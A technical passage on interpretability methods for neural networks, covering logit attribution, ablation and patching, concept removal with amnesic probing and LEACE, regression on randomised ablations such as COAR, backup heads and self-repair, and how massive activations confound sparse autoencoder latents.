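An analyst doesn't need a regression at the last layer, because the true coefficients for comparing two candidate answers are w_yes − w_no, the difference between two rows of the output matrix. If that difference is (1, 1) for two coordinates, a regression on correlated activations might still estimate (2, 0). The weights in the matrix have no standard error and don't depend on the prompts or on a regularization penalty.

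The same weights can also be used to calculate each network component's direct contribution to the log-odds. The final activation vector is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, divided by a normalising factor. A component's direct contribution is the dot product of its part of that vector with w_yes − w_no.

A direct contribution omits the component's effects through later layers. For example, a head might contribute nothing directly and still determine the answer by changing what a later head attends to. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares importance scores based on output weights with scores based on ablation, which removes or replaces a component's activation and measures the change in the output. The two scores were much less correlated than the researchers had expected.

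For earlier layers, the gradient gives the exact effect of a tiny change in each activation for a given input, again without fitting. Larger changes may have different effects. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) used gradients to predict how a small transformer would respond to interventions. The predictions explained 94% of the variance for moderate interventions and 82% for larger ones. Multiplying every gradient by one constant, estimated from eight trial interventions, raised the 82% to 95%.

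### Ablation and patching

Researchers who intervene on a component mainly choose between three replacements for its output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and patching replaces it with the component's output from a run on another prompt. To test whether a head affects tense, a researcher could run a model on "Yesterday she" and "Tomorrow she", copy the head's output from the first run into the second, and check whether the model continues the second prompt in the past tense.

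Interventions often contradict conclusions drawn from observation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews early ablation studies of BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads. Researchers could remove most heads with little effect, and the heads with the highest attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and ranked its heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. Ablating the top 50 heads caused no significant loss of performance, but ablating randomly chosen heads did. The heads that best matched known biology were therefore not the ones the model needed for the tested task. Without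 the random comparison, a reader might have concluded that removing any 50 heads would do little harm.

An ablation also has to remove the intended component. In a transformer, a matrix mixes the outputs of a layer's heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two versions of zero ablation in GPT-2. One zeroes a head's values before the mixing, and the other zeroes the same positions afterwards, when each position contains contributions from every head. The effects of the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

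### Removing a concept

A researcher can also remove a property from the activations without choosing a component. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this for six grammatical and naming properties in BERT's last layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated both steps until no new classifier beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

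As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for inputs that included the word BERT had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 62% | 90% |
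| Type of named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |

BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any removal. Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information didn't reduce word accuracy. With the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the start and end information reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did. Across all six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, although six cases are too few to estimate a correlation well. Elazar and colleagues point out that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

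The large drops in the first rows are harder to interpret. The procedure removed 738 directions for grammatical relations from activations with only 768 coordinates, so it inevitably destroyed other information. It needed so many because it removed the directions of classifier weights, which are filters and can differ from the direction of the difference in means. In the earlier example of truth and formality, a second probe could still classify 66% of statements correctly after the direction of the logistic coefficients was removed. Removing the difference in means instead would make the class averages equal and leave nothing for a linear probe to use.

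*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one difference-in-means direction for each class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the concept. Each method removed at most 45 directions, compared with up to 779 for the original method.

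| Word accuracy after removal (random control in brackets) | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With the original method, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did in two of the three cases. With the more precise methods, removing the property still lowered accuracy while the random controls barely did, which strengthened the evidence that BERT uses these properties. But the estimated effect of removing grammatical relations fell from more than 80 percentage points to between 7 and 15.

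Any of these methods can also remove a second property correlated with the first. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its final step. Accuracy returned to 97% for broad part of speech but only 74% for grammatical relations.

A probe may also work best at a different layer from the one where removing the feature matters most. *LEACE* (2023) found that the effect of removing part-of-speech information from BERT was concentrated in layer 11, while linear probes for part of speech work best in earlier layers.

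### Regression on randomised ablations

Regression can support causal claims if the researcher sets the features at random. Suppose we switch each component of a network on or off by independent coin flips, run the network, and repeat this many times. Let zⱼ be 1 when component j is on and 0 when it is off, and let y be the network's log-odds for some answer. In a least-squares regression of y on the switches, the coefficient of component j estimates

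βⱼ = E[ y | zⱼ = 1 ] − E[ y | zⱼ = 0 ]

which is the average effect of switching the component on. No upstream cause can confound it, because the coin flip alone determines zⱼ. Collinearity is also absent. Two heads may have outputs with a correlation of 0.99 on ordinary prompts, but their switches are still uncorrelated. If the residuals have a standard deviation of σ, each coefficient has a standard error of about 2σ/√m after m runs, or 0.06 for σ = 1 and 1,000 runs.

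The word "average" matters when components interact. Suppose heads A and B can each produce an answer without the other:

| Head A | Head B | Log-odds of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3.0 |
| on | off | 2.8 |
| off | on | 2.6 |
| off | off | 0.0 |

Switching A off lowers the log-odds by 0.4 when B is on and by 2.8 when B is off. If B is on half the time, A's regression coefficient is their average, 1.6.

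| Measure | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head alone | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Regression, each head on 50% of the time | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Regression, each head on 90% of the time | 0.64 | 0.44 |

All three rows are correct, but they describe different interventions. The first row predicts the effect of removing one head from the intact network. The coefficients in the other two rows depend on how many other heads are usually removed, so researchers need to report the ablation rate with them.

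Adding the product of the two switches as another column makes the fit exact:

y = 2.8 z_A + 2.6 z_B − 2.4 z_A z_B

The negative product term shows that the heads overlap. The coefficient of z_A is now the effect of head A when head B is off, so it is no longer an average.

Randomisation doesn't make the odds ratio collapsible, so a logistic regression on yes-or-no decisions would still have that problem. Least squares on the log-odds or the probability avoids it.

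### COAR and later methods

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, applied this idea to networks with thousands of components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), fits a separate regression for each input. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the components were 22,720 filters. For each image, the researchers zeroed a random 5% of the filters, recorded the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class, and repeated this 100,000 times.

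On new random subsets of the same size, the margins predicted from the coefficients had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of ablating each filter alone. The predictions from the coefficients therefore explain about 42% of the variance, which is useful for a network with so many possible interactions but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

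COAR chooses the same number of filters each time instead of choosing each filter independently, so the switches always add up to the same total. As with layer-normalised coordinates, the data therefore determine only the differences between coefficients, which are enough to rank the filters.

Shah and colleagues then used the coefficients to choose filters to remove. Ablating just eight of the 22,720 filters lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and preserved its overall accuracy. This intervention confirms that those eight filters together matter for that class.

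Far fewer runs can be enough if only a few components matter. Erramilli measured 32 components of a small transformer, four of which accounted for 98% of the total squared effect. A method that looks for a few large effects needed 12 random combinations to explain 94% of the variance in new combinations, while ridge regression needed 32. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also assumes that only a few components matter when finding the attention heads that a language model needs for a particular task. The reduction in runs disappears if many components matter or if their effects aren't additive.

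### Backup components

In a well-studied GPT-2 task, the effects of ablating two groups of attention heads don't add. The task is to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob visit a shop and Alice then hands somebody a book. The correct next word is "Bob". Erramilli ablated groups of heads that earlier research had linked to this task and measured the margin, which is the model's score for "Bob" minus its score for "Alice". On one prompt template, ablating three primary heads lowered the margin by 0.46, and ablating eight backup heads lowered it by 0.35. Ablating both groups lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum of the separate effects, so a researcher who tested each group only separately would underestimate the importance of both.

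Two other heads suppress names that earlier heads have promoted. Removing them raised the margin by an average of 2.27 over eight versions of the prompt. When the primary heads were also removed, there was little left to suppress, and the margin was only 0.14 higher than in the intact model.

Erramilli then fitted regressions to 239 partial ablations and tested each on combinations left out of the fit.

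| Regression | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Effects of the three groups added together | 75% |
| With a primary × backup term | 77% |
| With a primary × opposing term | 89% |
| With all three pairwise terms | 91% |

Including interactions doesn't always help. An additive model already explained 98% of the variance in refusals by Qwen 2.5 7B, and adding pairwise terms brought no detectable gain. But *ProxySPEX* (2025) found that interactions between heads in Llama 3.1 8B became more important in deeper layers, and that a method that included them was better than the lasso at choosing which heads to keep. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that a complete account would require a run for every subset of components. For GPT-2's 144 heads, that would be about 10⁴³ runs.

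When a component is ablated, the rest of the network can make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. Part of this can come from the final normalisation. Suppose a network's components add a total of 20 units towards an answer and the normalisation divides by 10, giving log-odds of 2.0. One head adds 4 of the units, so its direct contribution is 0.4. If removing the head also shrinks the divisor to 9, the other 16 units give 1.78, and the log-odds fall by only 0.22. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identify this change in scale and small sets of neurons as causes of self-repair. Across several families of models, they found that self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

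*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains some cases differently. A component that already opposes another in the intact model stops opposing it after the ablation, which looks like repair even though nothing new has become active.

Researchers can look for backup heads by ablating the primary heads and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), this method distinguished backup heads from others with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Researchers must already know which heads are primary to use it.

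### Replacement values and unnatural activations

An ablation effect depends on the value the researcher substitutes for the component's normal output. Removing GPT-2's primary and opposing heads together raised the margin for "Bob" by 0.14 with mean ablation and by 0.77 with zero ablation.

Setting a component to zero may give it a value that it never produces. Erramilli studied a small transformer built to follow a known program, in which one coordinate meant "true", another meant "false", and exactly one of them was active on any real input. Setting both to zero made the predictions worse than always guessing the average answer. The network does use these coordinates, but part of the damage came from a combination of values that no real input produces. Permutation importance has the same problem.

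Mean ablation usually stays closer to normal activations than zero ablation does, although the mean of a true-or-false feature is also a value that never occurs. It can also be too weak to distinguish between components. In a pilot test for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the practical versions of mean ablation barely separated groups of heads in a reasoning model. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation instead and treated large effects only as evidence that removing the heads completely impairs the model. If two replacement values rank the components similarly, the ranking is less likely to be an artefact of either value.

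### Massive activations and SAE latents

Ablating SAE latents adds another difficulty, because the SAE's training determines what each latent represents. In many language models, a few activation coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens. These massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs from different random starting points and ranked their latents by how much zeroing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In five models dominated by one direction, 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

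The SAEs had divided the dominant direction among 38 to 106 latents, about 1% of those in use. Each of these latents also pointed partly in other directions, and those extra parts cancelled when the latents were active together. Zeroing one latent left the extra parts of the others without their full counterbalance. In four models examined more closely, removing only the part of a latent outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage that zeroing the whole latent did. The ablation effects were real, but they came from how a particular SAE had divided the direction. A researcher who treated the top-ranked latents as the network's most important concepts would get a different list from another SAE.

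This is compatible with the earlier finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents in GPT-2 matter less than stable ones, because the reversal affects only the top of the ranking. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability. The reversal also depends on the model and the SAE. In the two Gemma 2 models, where one direction accounted for 70% to 78% of the variance, 87% of the top 50 latents had a match in one model and 92% in the other. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on their activations did not show the reversal in any model tested.

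For affected models, the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the SAE's output. This raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. For an already trained SAE, excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking had a similar effect.
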